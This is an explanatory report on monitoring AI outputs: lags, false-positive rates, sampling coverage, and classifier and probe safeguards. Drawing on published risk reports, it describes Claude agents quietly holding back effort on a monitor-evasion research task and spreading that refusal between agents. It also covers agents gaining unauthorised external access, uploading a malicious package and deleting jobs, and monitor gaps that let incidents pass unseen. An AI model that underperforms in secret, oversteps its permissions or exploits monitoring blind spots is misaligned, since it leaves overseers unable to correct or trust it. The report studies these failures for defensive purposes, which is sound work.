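# Monitoring high-volume AI outputs: detecting warning signs, sorting them and reviewing them in time

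## How a warning sign gets lost, and what the lag consists of

Output monitoring means recording what AI models write and do, searching the records for signs of trouble, and reporting any to people who can act on them. Companies that build or deploy large language models need some form of it because their models produce far more text than any staff could read, so software reads it first. The software may be a classifier, which is a model trained or prompted to sort text into categories such as allowed and prohibited, or a model reviewer, which is a language model that reads a whole session and scores or describes what is concerning in it. Either can flag a session as possibly concerning, and people then review as many of the flagged sessions as they have time for.

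The material comes from customers' conversations with a model, through an app or a programming interface, and from the work of agents, which are models that run commands, edit files and call other software over many steps. Agents work for customers and also inside the AI companies, which generate more sessions when they train and test models. A transcript is the full record of one conversation or session: inputs, outputs, tool calls and, where the company keeps it, the model's written reasoning.

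Checks on customer traffic look mainly for misuse, such as a request for help with a weapon or a break-in. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says publicly that it updates its classifiers and other detection methods according to how people use its models. Checks may also look for danger to a user or a third party, such as a user who writes about suicide or a thief who uses a customer's stolen account against that customer. With agents, the checks also cover the model's own behavior. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes a list of what Anthropic's internal monitors look for, which includes deceiving the user, sabotaging the assigned task, weakening the company's security and making agents harder to observe.

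That list comes from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, a 186-page document on the dangers of its own models. The report also describes a small case in which researchers asked several Claude agents to find training data that looks harmless to a monitor but would make a model trained on it misbehave. According to the blog commentary *Anthropic's AI Risk Report*, the agents shared one notebook and sent their datasets to an automated scoring pipeline, while the researchers mostly followed the scores, the datasets and some summaries. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the task amounted to optimising data to get past safety monitoring. It accepted that this was legitimate research in a controlled setting, but decided to stop looking for new techniques and only polish the old ones, and it recorded this decision in the notebook. Later agents did the same, and the scores still looked normal.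 Three days later, somebody noticed that progress was slower than expected, opened the notebook and found that the refusal had spread across several agents.

Anthropic did not think the episode had breached any safety defence. The company was troubled that a model had held back effort on safety research without anyone noticing at first, and that this behaviour had spread from agent to agent. thezvi is more sympathetic to Claude, since a cautious agent might well decline to invent new ways to corrupt a model, and guesses that the failure was one of process rather than alignment. For monitoring, it hardly matters who is right. The warning sign was written in plain words in a file that any of the researchers could have opened. The scores were accurate but stayed normal, because they rated the datasets rather than the agents' effort, and the agents were still producing decent datasets by known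 methods.

### From event to action

A warning sign must pass through several steps before anyone acts on it. Something concerning happens, and a system stores the transcript. An automated check scans the transcript and flags it. The flag waits in a queue until a person reads the transcript and decides whether the concern is real. If it is, someone suspends an account, stops a run, repairs a setting or gets help to a person in danger.

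GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes much the same sequence for the agents that AI companies use in their own work. "Offline" monitoring checks recorded transcripts after the agent has acted, so it can lead only to a later response. A real-time check finishes before the output is sent or the action runs, so it can block it.

A warning sign can be lost at any step, most plainly when the activity is never recorded. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, describes how an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, and these also ran unmonitored. One of them deleted a large number of jobs, which is how people found out.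 Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to check this against. A missing record can thus deprive a company of both the alert and the means to explain what happened. Anthropic's later post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, reports that the company had extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents.

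Even where a record exists, it may go unscanned. Coverage, the share of transcripts that a given check reads, is tiny for some traffic. According to rud.is, Anthropic's monitor sampled 0.2% of one category of internal traffic, requests that show signs of tool use but do not come from the common agent programs. A single bad session in that category had about one chance in 500 of being read.

A deliberate search can also miss incidents if it doesn't cover all the relevant transcripts. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic later explained that it had relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Staff found these in August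 while gathering files for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, and they included a fourth incident, from January. thezvi counts the episode as evidence against Anthropic's argument that its monitoring would reveal a badly misbehaving model, because Anthropic began the search only after events at OpenAI prompted it.

A warning sign can also be lost because no flag is recorded. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran the traffic of its human-feedback contractors, who rate and test model answers, without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives the number of chats, and rud.is puts the number of people at roughly 50,000. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the log of classifier flags, so reviewers had nothing to review. Because the company had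 kept transcripts, it could later check them using a newer model as classifier. This check flagged 62 transcripts that did not come from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break the safeguards), and the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. In the case of the deleted jobs, by contrast, no record survived and the question of intent stays open.

A monitor can also run as designed and flag nothing. Anthropic tested its new offline monitors, which read the model's reasoning, on the incidents from its cybersecurity tests. The monitors would have missed the worst incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated, so the monitor treated the harm as not real.

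Flags can still be lost after that. A second filtering stage may discard them, they may wait in the queue until they no longer matter, or a reviewer may misjudge them. At Anthropic, the last step before escalation is manual review by researchers, who read only about 50 transcripts a week, according to a company statement quoted by thezvi.

Losses compound along the chain. If each of the six steps after the event passes on 90% of signs, and the steps fail independently, only 53% of signs lead to action. A high success rate at one step is therefore weak evidence that the whole chain works. A check that flags 90% of the concerning transcripts it reads, but reads only a random quarter of all transcripts, flags about 22.5% of the concerning ones. GovAI makes this criticism of current company reporting. Anthropic has published how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, which are transcripts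 constructed to contain harmful actions, but not how often those transcripts get past the later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged everything that employees had flagged independently, but this offers little reassurance if employees notice only the obvious cases.

*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* draws the harsher conclusion that existing detection systems were almost never the first to detect the problem in the failures the company disclosed. That seems a fair description of those cases, but it is weaker evidence about monitoring in general. The cases come from a chapter on failures of the safety process, and a problem that a monitor caught within the hour would have had little reason to appear there.

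### The three lags

Warning signs that are not lost still arrive late, and the delay has three parts. Detection lag is the time from the concerning event to the first flag or report. Review lag is the time from that flag or report to a person's judgement of it. Response lag is the time from that judgement to an action that stops or limits the harm.

In the notebook case, nearly all the known delay was detection lag. Three days passed before anyone had a reason to look, and the judgement was easy once somebody had opened the notebook. The January incident in the cybersecurity tests had a detection lag of about seven months. In another episode in the Risk Report, from April 2026, the parts of the delay are easier to separate. According to rud.is, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an access key, which let them reach models including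 the restricted Claude Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. If the contractors had access for the full two weeks (336 hours), review and response together made up less than half a percent of the delay.

Splitting the lag into parts is useful because each part has a different remedy. Adding reviewers shortens the review lag, but it would not have helped with the notebook, which no check had flagged. Response lag depends on whether the person who judges the flag has the authority to stop anything. GovAI asks companies to publish the time between an attack and its detection. This would be a real advance, but outsiders could compare the figures only if each company also stated whether it counts an attack as detected when a check flags it or when a person judges the flag.

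When a warning sign drops out of the chain, the delay lasts until something unrelated leads someone to it. In the cases above, the triggers were slow progress, missing jobs and a request for files.

### Why most flags are false

Even if every link works and the detector is very good, reviewers may still get more flags than they can read. Explaining why requires four rates.

- The base rate is the share of all transcripts that are truly concerning.
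- Recall is the share of truly concerning transcripts that the check flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless transcripts that the check flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that are truly concerning.

Take a company with 10 million transcripts a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is concerning. That makes 100 concerning transcripts. The check reads everything, has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so it handles 999 of every 1,000 harmless transcripts correctly. These are round numbers for illustration. One day looks like this:

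| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerning | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |
| Total | about 10,090 | about 9,989,910 | 10,000,000 |

Precision is 90 divided by 10,090, or 0.9%, so reviewers have to open about 112 flagged transcripts for each concerning one they find. The check also misses ten concerning transcripts. At ten minutes per transcript, a day's flags take about 1,680 hours to review, which would require about 210 people working eight-hour days, every day of the year.

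It is tempting to blame the detector. A false-positive rate of 0.1% sounds as if one flag in a thousand were false, when in fact 99 in a hundred are. The two figures answer different questions: the first starts from harmless transcripts and counts the flags among them, the second starts from flags and counts the harmless transcripts. Mixing them up is the base-rate fallacy. With b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate,

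precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f).

When b is very small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless f is very small too. If concerning transcripts were a thousand times more common, at 1 in 100, the same detector would produce 90,000 true flags and 9,900 false ones in a day, raising precision to 90%.

The check flags 90% of concerning transcripts and 0.1% of harmless ones, so a flag multiplies the odds that a transcript is concerning by 900. That is strong evidence by most standards, but the odds started at 1 to 99,999, so after the flag they are still only about 1 to 111.

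The formula also shows that reducing false positives would raise precision far more than improving recall would. Perfect recall would raise the true flags from 90 to 100 and precision from 0.9% to 1.0%. Cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth, 0.01%, would leave about 1,000 false flags and raise precision to 8%. For half of all flags to be real, the check could flag only about one harmless transcript in 111,000, so its false-positive rate would have to fall to roughly the base rate.

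Computer security faced this problem long before language models. The classic statement is Axelsson's 2000 paper *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, which considers systems that watch a computer network for break-ins. His "Bayesian detection rate", the probability of an intrusion given an alarm, is the same as precision in the list above. He showed that, under reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate limits the performance of the whole system, and that a substantial Bayesian detection rate requires a false-alarm rate so low that it may be unattainable in some cases.

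After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal sources. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed on 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2%. The search found the four known incidents, seven runs in all, and nothing else as severe. If it missed none, the base rate for incidents of that severity was about 1 in 69 million. Low precision in the first stage is not a fault, because that stage was looking for internet access rather than misconduct. Anthropic gave the second reading to Claude. At ten minutes per transcript, it would have taken people 1.5 million hours.

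Flags with low precision still have value, but they are hard to handle. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a later paper on the same problem, explains that acting on every signal is costly because so many are false, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. Staff who face 111 false flags for every true one will drift towards ignoring them. Lecture slides from UT Austin warn that frequent false alarms can lead people to disable a detection system or ignore it, and the warning sign is then lost at a step that appears to be working. One remedy is to scan the traffic where trouble is more likely, which raises the base rate. If all 100 concerning transcripts in the example lay in a known tenth of the traffic, running the same check on that tenth alone would produce about 1,090 flags instead of 10,090, with the same 90 true ones among them. This depends on knowing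 in advance which tenth to scan.

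## Choosing what to record and scan

A company can focus its scanning where trouble is more likely only if someone has decided where that is. For each source of traffic, it chooses whether to store the transcripts, how long to keep them and what share of them each check covers. A low scanning rate is the easiest of these choices to correct later, because the company can still scan stored transcripts with a better monitor or a more precise question. Transcripts that it deleted or never stored cannot be recovered for this.

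### What Anthropic's monitors read

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report gives scanning rates for internal use of its models, which covers work by its staff and their agents but not customers' conversations. Two monitors scan this work after the fact. One, built on Claude Opus 4.6, reads only what the model wrote in a given call. The other, built on Claude Opus 4.8, also reads the prompt, which in an agent session normally contains the task and what the agent has done so far. The table follows the passage that thezvi quotes.

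| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with written reasoning, from the most common agent programs | Output only | All |
| Other outputs with written reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Calls from the most common coding agents in which a tool call might have a real impact | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other programming-interface traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
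| All traffic, as an additional sample | Prompt and output | 0.02%, not consistently |
| Anything that the output-only monitor flags | Prompt and output | All |

The first row covers only outputs that come with written reasoning, and the monitor covers only "most internal users", so its coverage is incomplete. thezvi worries about the phrase "no subsampling" and finds it hard to interpret next to the other rates. It most likely means that the monitor reads every output with written reasoning and a sample of the rest.

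rud.is gives the same percentages but describes the 0.02% as the rate for all *other* traffic, whereas the quoted passage describes an additional sample of all traffic. The quotation is the better evidence. For traffic that belongs to no other row, the chance of being read is 0.02% either way.

Anthropic also deliberately excludes some non-coding uses from offline monitoring, although it logs most of them, and it excludes steps in which the agent calls no tool, on the theory that such steps cannot be dangerous. thezvi objects that a model might use those steps to plan or to try to persuade its user, and would give every output at least a small random chance of being read. The 0.02% sample comes closest to that idea, but Anthropic does not apply it consistently.

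The February 2026 edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), described a simpler arrangement, in which a single monitor built on Claude Opus 4.5 checked the coding agent Claude Code. For more than 90% of employees, it ran on at least 10% of the agent's code edits and shell commands. That 10% can't be compared directly with the later 25%, because the first figure is a share of all edits and commands and the second is a share of calls that might have an impact. The bigger change is the addition of the output-only monitor, which scans everything in its main class. The number of transcripts researchers read manually also rose, from about 20 a week to about 50. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an assessment of Claude Mythos Preview published in April between the two editions, acknowledged errors in the company's monitoring and listed better coverage among the improvements still to make.

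### How sampling delays the first sighting

Suppose a monitor reads each concerning event with probability s, independently of the others, and recognises whatever it reads. It misses one event with probability 1 − s and misses all of k events with probability (1 − s)^k, so

chance of seeing at least one of k events = 1 − (1 − s)^k.

On average, the first sighting comes at event number 1/s. Reaching a 95% chance of at least one sighting takes k = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − s) events, which is close to 3/s when s is small.

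| Share read | Average event number of the first sighting | Events needed for an even chance | Events needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| 10% | 10 | 7 | 29 |
| 5% | 20 | 14 | 59 |
| 0.2% | 500 | 347 | 1,497 |
| 0.02% | 5,000 | 3,466 | 14,978 |

The time it takes to detect misbehavior depends on the sampling rate and on how often the misbehavior happens. If an agent misbehaves in a certain way once a week, a 25% sample will catch it after four weeks on average, while a 0.2% sample will take 500 weeks, or nearly ten years.

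Random sampling can therefore detect frequent behavior but is likely to miss a single event, however serious. According to rud.is, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk all happened in traffic that the company sampled at 0.2%. If the seven runs found in its later search were all in that traffic, and the company had sampled whole runs at random, the chance of drawing any of them would have been 1.4%.

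The chance that a bad session gets read also depends on whether the company samples individual model calls or whole sessions. The quoted passage refers to prompts and completions (single outputs), which suggests that Anthropic samples individual calls. If each call is sampled independently at a rate of 0.2%, the monitor has a 33% chance of reading at least one call from a run of 200. The one-in-500 chance given in the previous section for a bad session therefore holds only if the session consists of a single call or the company samples whole sessions.

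A late call is also more informative than an early one, because its prompt repeats the history. This probably explains why, in rud.is' account, roughly half of the text from agent programs passes through the prompt-reading monitor at some point, although the main sampling rate is 25%. Anthropic noted that the February monitor similarly analysed all earlier actions in the session along with the latest one, so its coverage exceeded 10% of actions. If the draws were independent, an action followed by 20 more edits or commands had an 89% chance of being read.

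When a company samples whole accounts, its chance of seeing a concerning event depends on how those events are spread across accounts. Suppose it picks 5% of its accounts at random and reads everything they do. If 59 concerning events come from 59 accounts, the chance of seeing at least one is 95%. If all 59 come from one account, the chance is only 5%. The average number of events read is about three in both cases, but in the second case the company reads either all 59 or none.

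Reading whole accounts gives reviewers context. Suppose one account sends twenty requests that look harmless individually, and a reviewer must see at least five to recognise the pattern. A 5% sample of single requests would include enough of them about 0.3% of the time, while a 5% sample of accounts would include all twenty 5% of the time. Picking new accounts every week would help catch offenders who spread their requests over a long period, since an account active for 14 weeks has about an even chance of being picked at least once.

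A company can combine the two designs by sampling single requests and retrieving the rest of the session or account whenever one is flagged. Anthropic's arrangement partly does this, since the prompt-reading monitor covers everything the output-only monitor flags. However, a company can retrieve an account's history only if it has kept it.

The formula also assumes that monitors catch every event they read, but real monitors miss some. If the misses were random, multiplying the sampling rate by the monitor's recall would correct for this. But a monitor that misreads one event tends to misread every similar event for the same reason, so more sampling helps only with events the monitor can recognise. For example, the monitors that would have missed Mythos 5's malicious upload because the model had called its surroundings simulated would have missed it even at 100% coverage.

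### Why companies scan and keep less than everything

The most obvious reason to sample is to save computation, and for agents the computation needed grows faster than the length of the session. In a session of 100 equally long steps, an output-only monitor reads 100 steps' worth of text. A monitor that reads the full prompt at every call reads one step, then two, then three, for a total of 5,050, about fifty times as much. Software can reuse some of the earlier processing, but the difference is large enough to make it understandable that Anthropic runs its output-only monitor on everything in its main class and its full-prompt monitor on a quarter. However, the output alone doesn't show what the user asked for or permitted, which may make it hard to tell an authorised deletion from an unauthorised one.

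Reading the session once at the end would mean processing only 100 steps, but the monitor couldn't detect a problem until the session finished, and an agent may work for days.

Another way to save money is to run a cheap filter over all traffic, like the first stage of Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts. Such a filter finds a single rare event that a 0.2% sample would almost certainly miss, if its designers chose the right signs to look for. Random sampling doesn't depend on choosing signs in advance, so a company has reason to run both.

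Privacy is a second reason. In February, a fairly small minority of Anthropic's employees had opted out of the coding-agent monitor, for example because they used Claude Code with customers' data and the monitor could not yet provide the protections that data required. Anthropic also did not monitor Claude Gov, a version of its models for national-security work, whose users hold at least a Secret clearance and work inside accredited networks. Clearances reduce the risk that a user has bad intentions but not the risk that the model misbehaves, which people have to notice without a monitor's help if the traffic is unmonitored.

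Customers may also insist that the provider keep none of their data. Under this zero-retention arrangement, a real-time check can still examine each request as it arrives, but nobody can search the traffic afterwards or compare today's request with last week's. rud.is reports that Anthropic is moving towards keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models, and gives two reasons. Preparations for a cyberattack or a biological weapon may consist of requests that look harmless unless they are seen together. Also, someone who steals a customer's account or access key may use it against that customer. Anthropic says it has seen such attacks and caught several only by examining many requests over time.

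The security blogger considers this the usual argument for keeping security records, since checks on single events miss campaigns, but expects heavily regulated customers to dislike the change. Their objection is also reasonable, because someone could steal, demand or misuse the conversations during the thirty days they are stored, and the customer bears much of that risk.

A 30-day window is long enough for a campaign that lasts days or weeks, but much too short for the faults a company finds in its own work. Anthropic found the January incident in its cybersecurity tests about seven months later, and the gap in its contractors' traffic lasted eleven months. If the company had deleted those conversations after 30 days, only about 12 million of the 133 million exchanges would have been left to search when the gap closed, assuming an even flow. A company might keep less sensitive data for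 longer, such as the version of each check that ran and its result. It could not rescan the text from these records, but it could see which traffic no check had read.

Records other than transcripts can shorten the delay too. A network log can show that a supposedly isolated test has reached the internet, even if nobody has read the transcript. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, US congressman Casar asks whether anyone had noticed unexpected outbound network traffic in the test environments before 23 July.

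### The contractor-feedback gap

According to The Next Web, the eleven-month monitoring gap in the traffic of Anthropic's feedback contractors began in May 2025, when the company first deployed models with classifiers against biological-weapons misuse. Most of the roughly 50,000 contractors could hold open-ended conversations instead of only rating a fixed set of answers. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and Anthropic concedes that many of these vendors could not have screened out even the actors in its lower threat category, which covers known weapons rather than new ones.

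The setting that turned off both the blocking and the log of flags was meant for internal use. Being able to turn off the blocking is useful because staff who test dangerous requests need to see answers that a classifier would withhold. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the classifiers still produced verdicts that the system then discarded, or produced none. Either way, reviewers saw no flags, just as they would have if nobody had asked for anything dangerous. If the company had turned off only the blocking, reviewers would have had a queue of flags to read within days.

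In its February report, Anthropic said its misuse monitors were deployed "heavily but not universally on internal traffic". That was accurate, but readers were unlikely to guess that traffic with an internal-use setting included conversations by about 50,000 people outside the company. Anthropic now acknowledges that it did not consider the feedback platforms as a source of risk in that report.

The accounts also do not explain how the gap was discovered. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to the contractors who had obtained an access key through the same platforms. The restricted model they reached also ran without the blocking classifiers. Investigating that case could easily have exposed the wider problem, but this is an inference from the dates.

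For the later check of the stored transcripts, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent during the affected period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 62 were the ones mentioned earlier, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. The closest thing to misuse they found was a handful of conversations that might serve both legitimate and harmful purposes.

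Anthropic concludes that the gap very probably did not increase real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. In its view, serious help with a biological weapon takes repeated exchanges over weeks. thezvi agrees that long interactions are more dangerous but doubts that short ones are safe, since someone stuck at a single step may need only one good answer.

The scan is decent evidence against widespread, obvious misuse, but much weaker evidence about rare or subtle misuse. The model checked what people wrote, so it could have missed a dangerous answer to an innocuous question. The accounts also don't give its recall, the share of misuse it caught. Reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts would not have established this, because even 3,000 harmless ones in a row would show only that misuse occurred in fewer than about one in a thousand unflagged transcripts.

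The red-teaming transcripts are the weakest part. Anthropic writes that a threat actor could probably have got hired at a vendor for a red-teaming role, so a transcript labeled as red-teaming could still contain real misuse. If ten of the 378 transcripts had contained real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have had about a 57% chance of including at least one. Reading all 378 would have taken 63 hours at ten minutes each, which seems a modest amount of work after eleven months without a record.

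Anthropic has since raised its rating of February's risk from very low to low. It also writes that the discovery makes it more likely that similar gaps exist, which thezvi considers exactly the right worry.

### Checking that the checks run

The remedy is an inventory of traffic sources that lists, for each source, the users, the retention period, the rate at which each check scans the traffic and the person responsible. It is safer to build the inventory from the systems that run the models than from memory, because every request uses computing time on those systems, even if nobody remembers its source. An inventory written from memory would probably have had the same gap as the February report.

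The company can then compare, source by source, how many requests it served, how many transcripts it stored and how many each check read. The commentary *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* proposes this comparison and also proposes that, before a request goes through, an independent service write an unchangeable receipt with the task's identifier and the version of the settings. On the feedback platforms, a daily comparison would have shown roughly 400,000 exchanges served and none with a classifier result. Anthropic is now building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than its standard ones. Those controls act before an agent starts, and the comparison would catch whatever gets past them.

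Blocking and logging also need separate switches. A team with a good reason to turn off blocking rarely has a good reason to turn off logging. With blocking off, the classifier can still scan the team's traffic and store its verdicts, so a reviewer can check whether the traffic matches the reason for the exemption. If the team also needs to turn off logging, for instance to protect personal data, that should require separate approval and have an end date.

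The company also needs an alarm that goes off when a detector stops producing flags. How long the alarm should wait depends on how many flags the detector normally produces. If it averages m flags a day, at random times, the chance of none in d days is e^(−md). The later scan of the feedback traffic flagged 1,197 transcripts in about eleven months, or 3.6 a day. At that rate, the chance of no flags is about 3% for one day and about 1 in 45,000 for three days in a row. The alarm would have had to allow for longer gaps, because real flags would have come in bursts during red-teaming and the original classifiers might have flagged fewer transcripts than Sonnet 5 did. Even so, it could have gone off within weeks.

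An alarm for sudden drops would have missed the gap, because these platforms had had no flags from the first day. A new source therefore needs either an expected number of flags, based on similar traffic, or a direct test.

A company can test a detector directly by planting a case that it should flag and checking whether it does. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recommends doing this regularly, and treating the whole layer as compromised if a planted case gets through. The case must take the same route and use the same settings as ordinary traffic. A test sent through the customer interface would have passed throughout the eleven months when the classifiers were absent from the feedback platforms. If the company reads only 0.2% of a source, it should also send the planted case straight to the monitor, because sampling would otherwise miss it 499 times out of 500. The company can check the sampling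 separately by comparing the number of requests served with the number of transcripts read.

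## Checks that run before an output or action goes through

A real-time check, unlike a scan of stored transcripts, can stop harm before it happens. It scores the request, the part of the answer written so far or the proposed tool call. Software then compares the score with a threshold and lets the material pass, blocks it or asks a person to confirm it. This nearly eliminates the detection, review and response lags, but only for material the check recognises.

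A check can also steer an answer instead of blocking it. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that add instructions to the model's prompt when a user seems to want spam or malware. In a narrow set of cases, the classifiers stop the answer entirely.

### Text classifiers on requests and answers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built the best-known early system of this kind at Anthropic. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content, and had a language model generate examples of both. On these they trained two classifiers, which work in sequence:

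1. The input classifier reads the request and can block it before the model answers.
2. Once the model starts writing, the output classifier gives a new score after every token (a word or piece of a word). The score estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful.
3. If the score crosses the threshold, the software stops the answer.

The user keeps whatever text has already appeared, so the output classifier has to recognise a harmful answer early.

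Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model past its safeguards on nearly all questions in a field. The attackers spent an estimated 3,000-plus hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody got answers to all ten, even at half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable as a product.

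A second version, trained to block help with chemical weapons, interfered much less with normal use. On 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and it added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 86% to under 5%. The paper's two best-known results therefore come from different systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, but the version with few refusals faced only automated attacks. The refusal rate also depends on how much the constitution restricts. With the prototype's broader constitution, the improved method wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

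One attacker seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the answer immediately, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through. Sharma and colleagues therefore recommend testing both the classifier and the surrounding software against attacks.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's successor to an older pair of classifiers, one of which judged the request and the other the answer. A request and an answer can each look harmless alone but be harmful together, so the new exchange classifier reads the answer along with the request that produced it. Attackers found serious weaknesses in the new system about half as often per attempt, but it used 50% more computation than the old pair.

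### Probes on the model's activations

A separate classifier has to process the text all over again, whereas a probe reuses work the monitored model has already done. As a model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability of harm:

p = σ(w · x + b).

Here x is the list of activations at a token, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that maps any sum to a value between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate language model needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

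The scores of single tokens are noisy, and one stray peak could stop a harmless answer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the score over 16 tokens in training and keep a running average in use. Their labels describe an entire exchange, but a harmful exchange often begins harmlessly, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for giving that beginning a low score. Their method gives most weight to the tokens with the highest scores, so it penalises the probe only slightly for a low score on a harmless beginning but heavily for a confident false alarm.

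In a test of the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, nearly as few as with a classifier built on the much larger Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than that classifier did. The attacks were also recorded before the test, so nobody had adapted them to the probe.

Long prompts caused a different problem at Google DeepMind. For *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The simplest probe averages its score over the whole prompt, so a harmful request of 50 tokens has almost no effect in a prompt of 900,000. Using the highest single score avoids this, but a long harmless prompt then has many more chances to produce a high score by mistake. On very long prompts,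 one probe of this type caught every attack but also flagged 82% of the harmless prompts. The team selected a probe that computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest.

The table compares it with the simple averaging probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash when they prompted that model to act as a classifier.

| Test set | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
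|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts wrongly flagged** | | | |
| Ordinary coding prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Legitimate security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Very long coding prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Short requests | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Requests inside very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that turn malicious over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
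| Requests that another model disguised | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

These results look much worse than Anthropic's 1.4%, but the tasks differ. A request to attack a system closely resembles a request to test or defend one, and Kramár and colleagues suspect that some of their test labels are wrong. They also set the threshold by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because real attacks are rare and false alarms annoy many people. A lower threshold would have caught more attacks. The findings informed the probes that Google has since put into Gemini.

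### Cascades

A cascade runs a cheap check on everything and a costlier one on whatever the first finds suspicious. If the checks cost c₁ and c₂ per exchange, and the first passes on a share e, then

average cost = c₁ + e × c₂.

Cunningham and colleagues first built a cascade from two language models. The first was about a third the size of the second and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. If the larger model uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The first model accounts for 77% of that, so further savings had to come from that stage. They replaced the first model with a probe, which uses almost no compute and passed on about 5.5% of traffic. The cascade then uses about 0.055 units, about an eighth as much as before, which matches the saving they report.

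In the final system, the probe scores every exchange as the model writes. When the score crosses a threshold, the system calls a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. The combination works better than either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

| System | Computation relative to the older classifiers | Serious weaknesses found | Live traffic refused |
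|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade of probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The first column of figures gives each safeguard's cost relative to the other safeguards, not to the model they protect. The 0.050% comes from a month of live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026. During that month the new system ran in shadow mode, meaning it scored exchanges but its verdicts did not affect users.

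Cunningham and colleagues compare their final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in the 2025 paper. This overstates the progress, because the older design refused only 0.073% when they rebuilt it. Two systems in the table that use more compute than the final one refused even less, so the clear gain from the probe is that it reduces compute.

The falling counts are also weaker evidence of robustness than they appear. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The questions and payments changed between rounds too. It is more reassuring that nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Nobody in the bounty program found one for the two-model cascade either, but experts outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

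Kramár and colleagues' cascade uses two thresholds on the probe's score. It passes prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. The cascade made fewer weighted errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide and mostly overlap.

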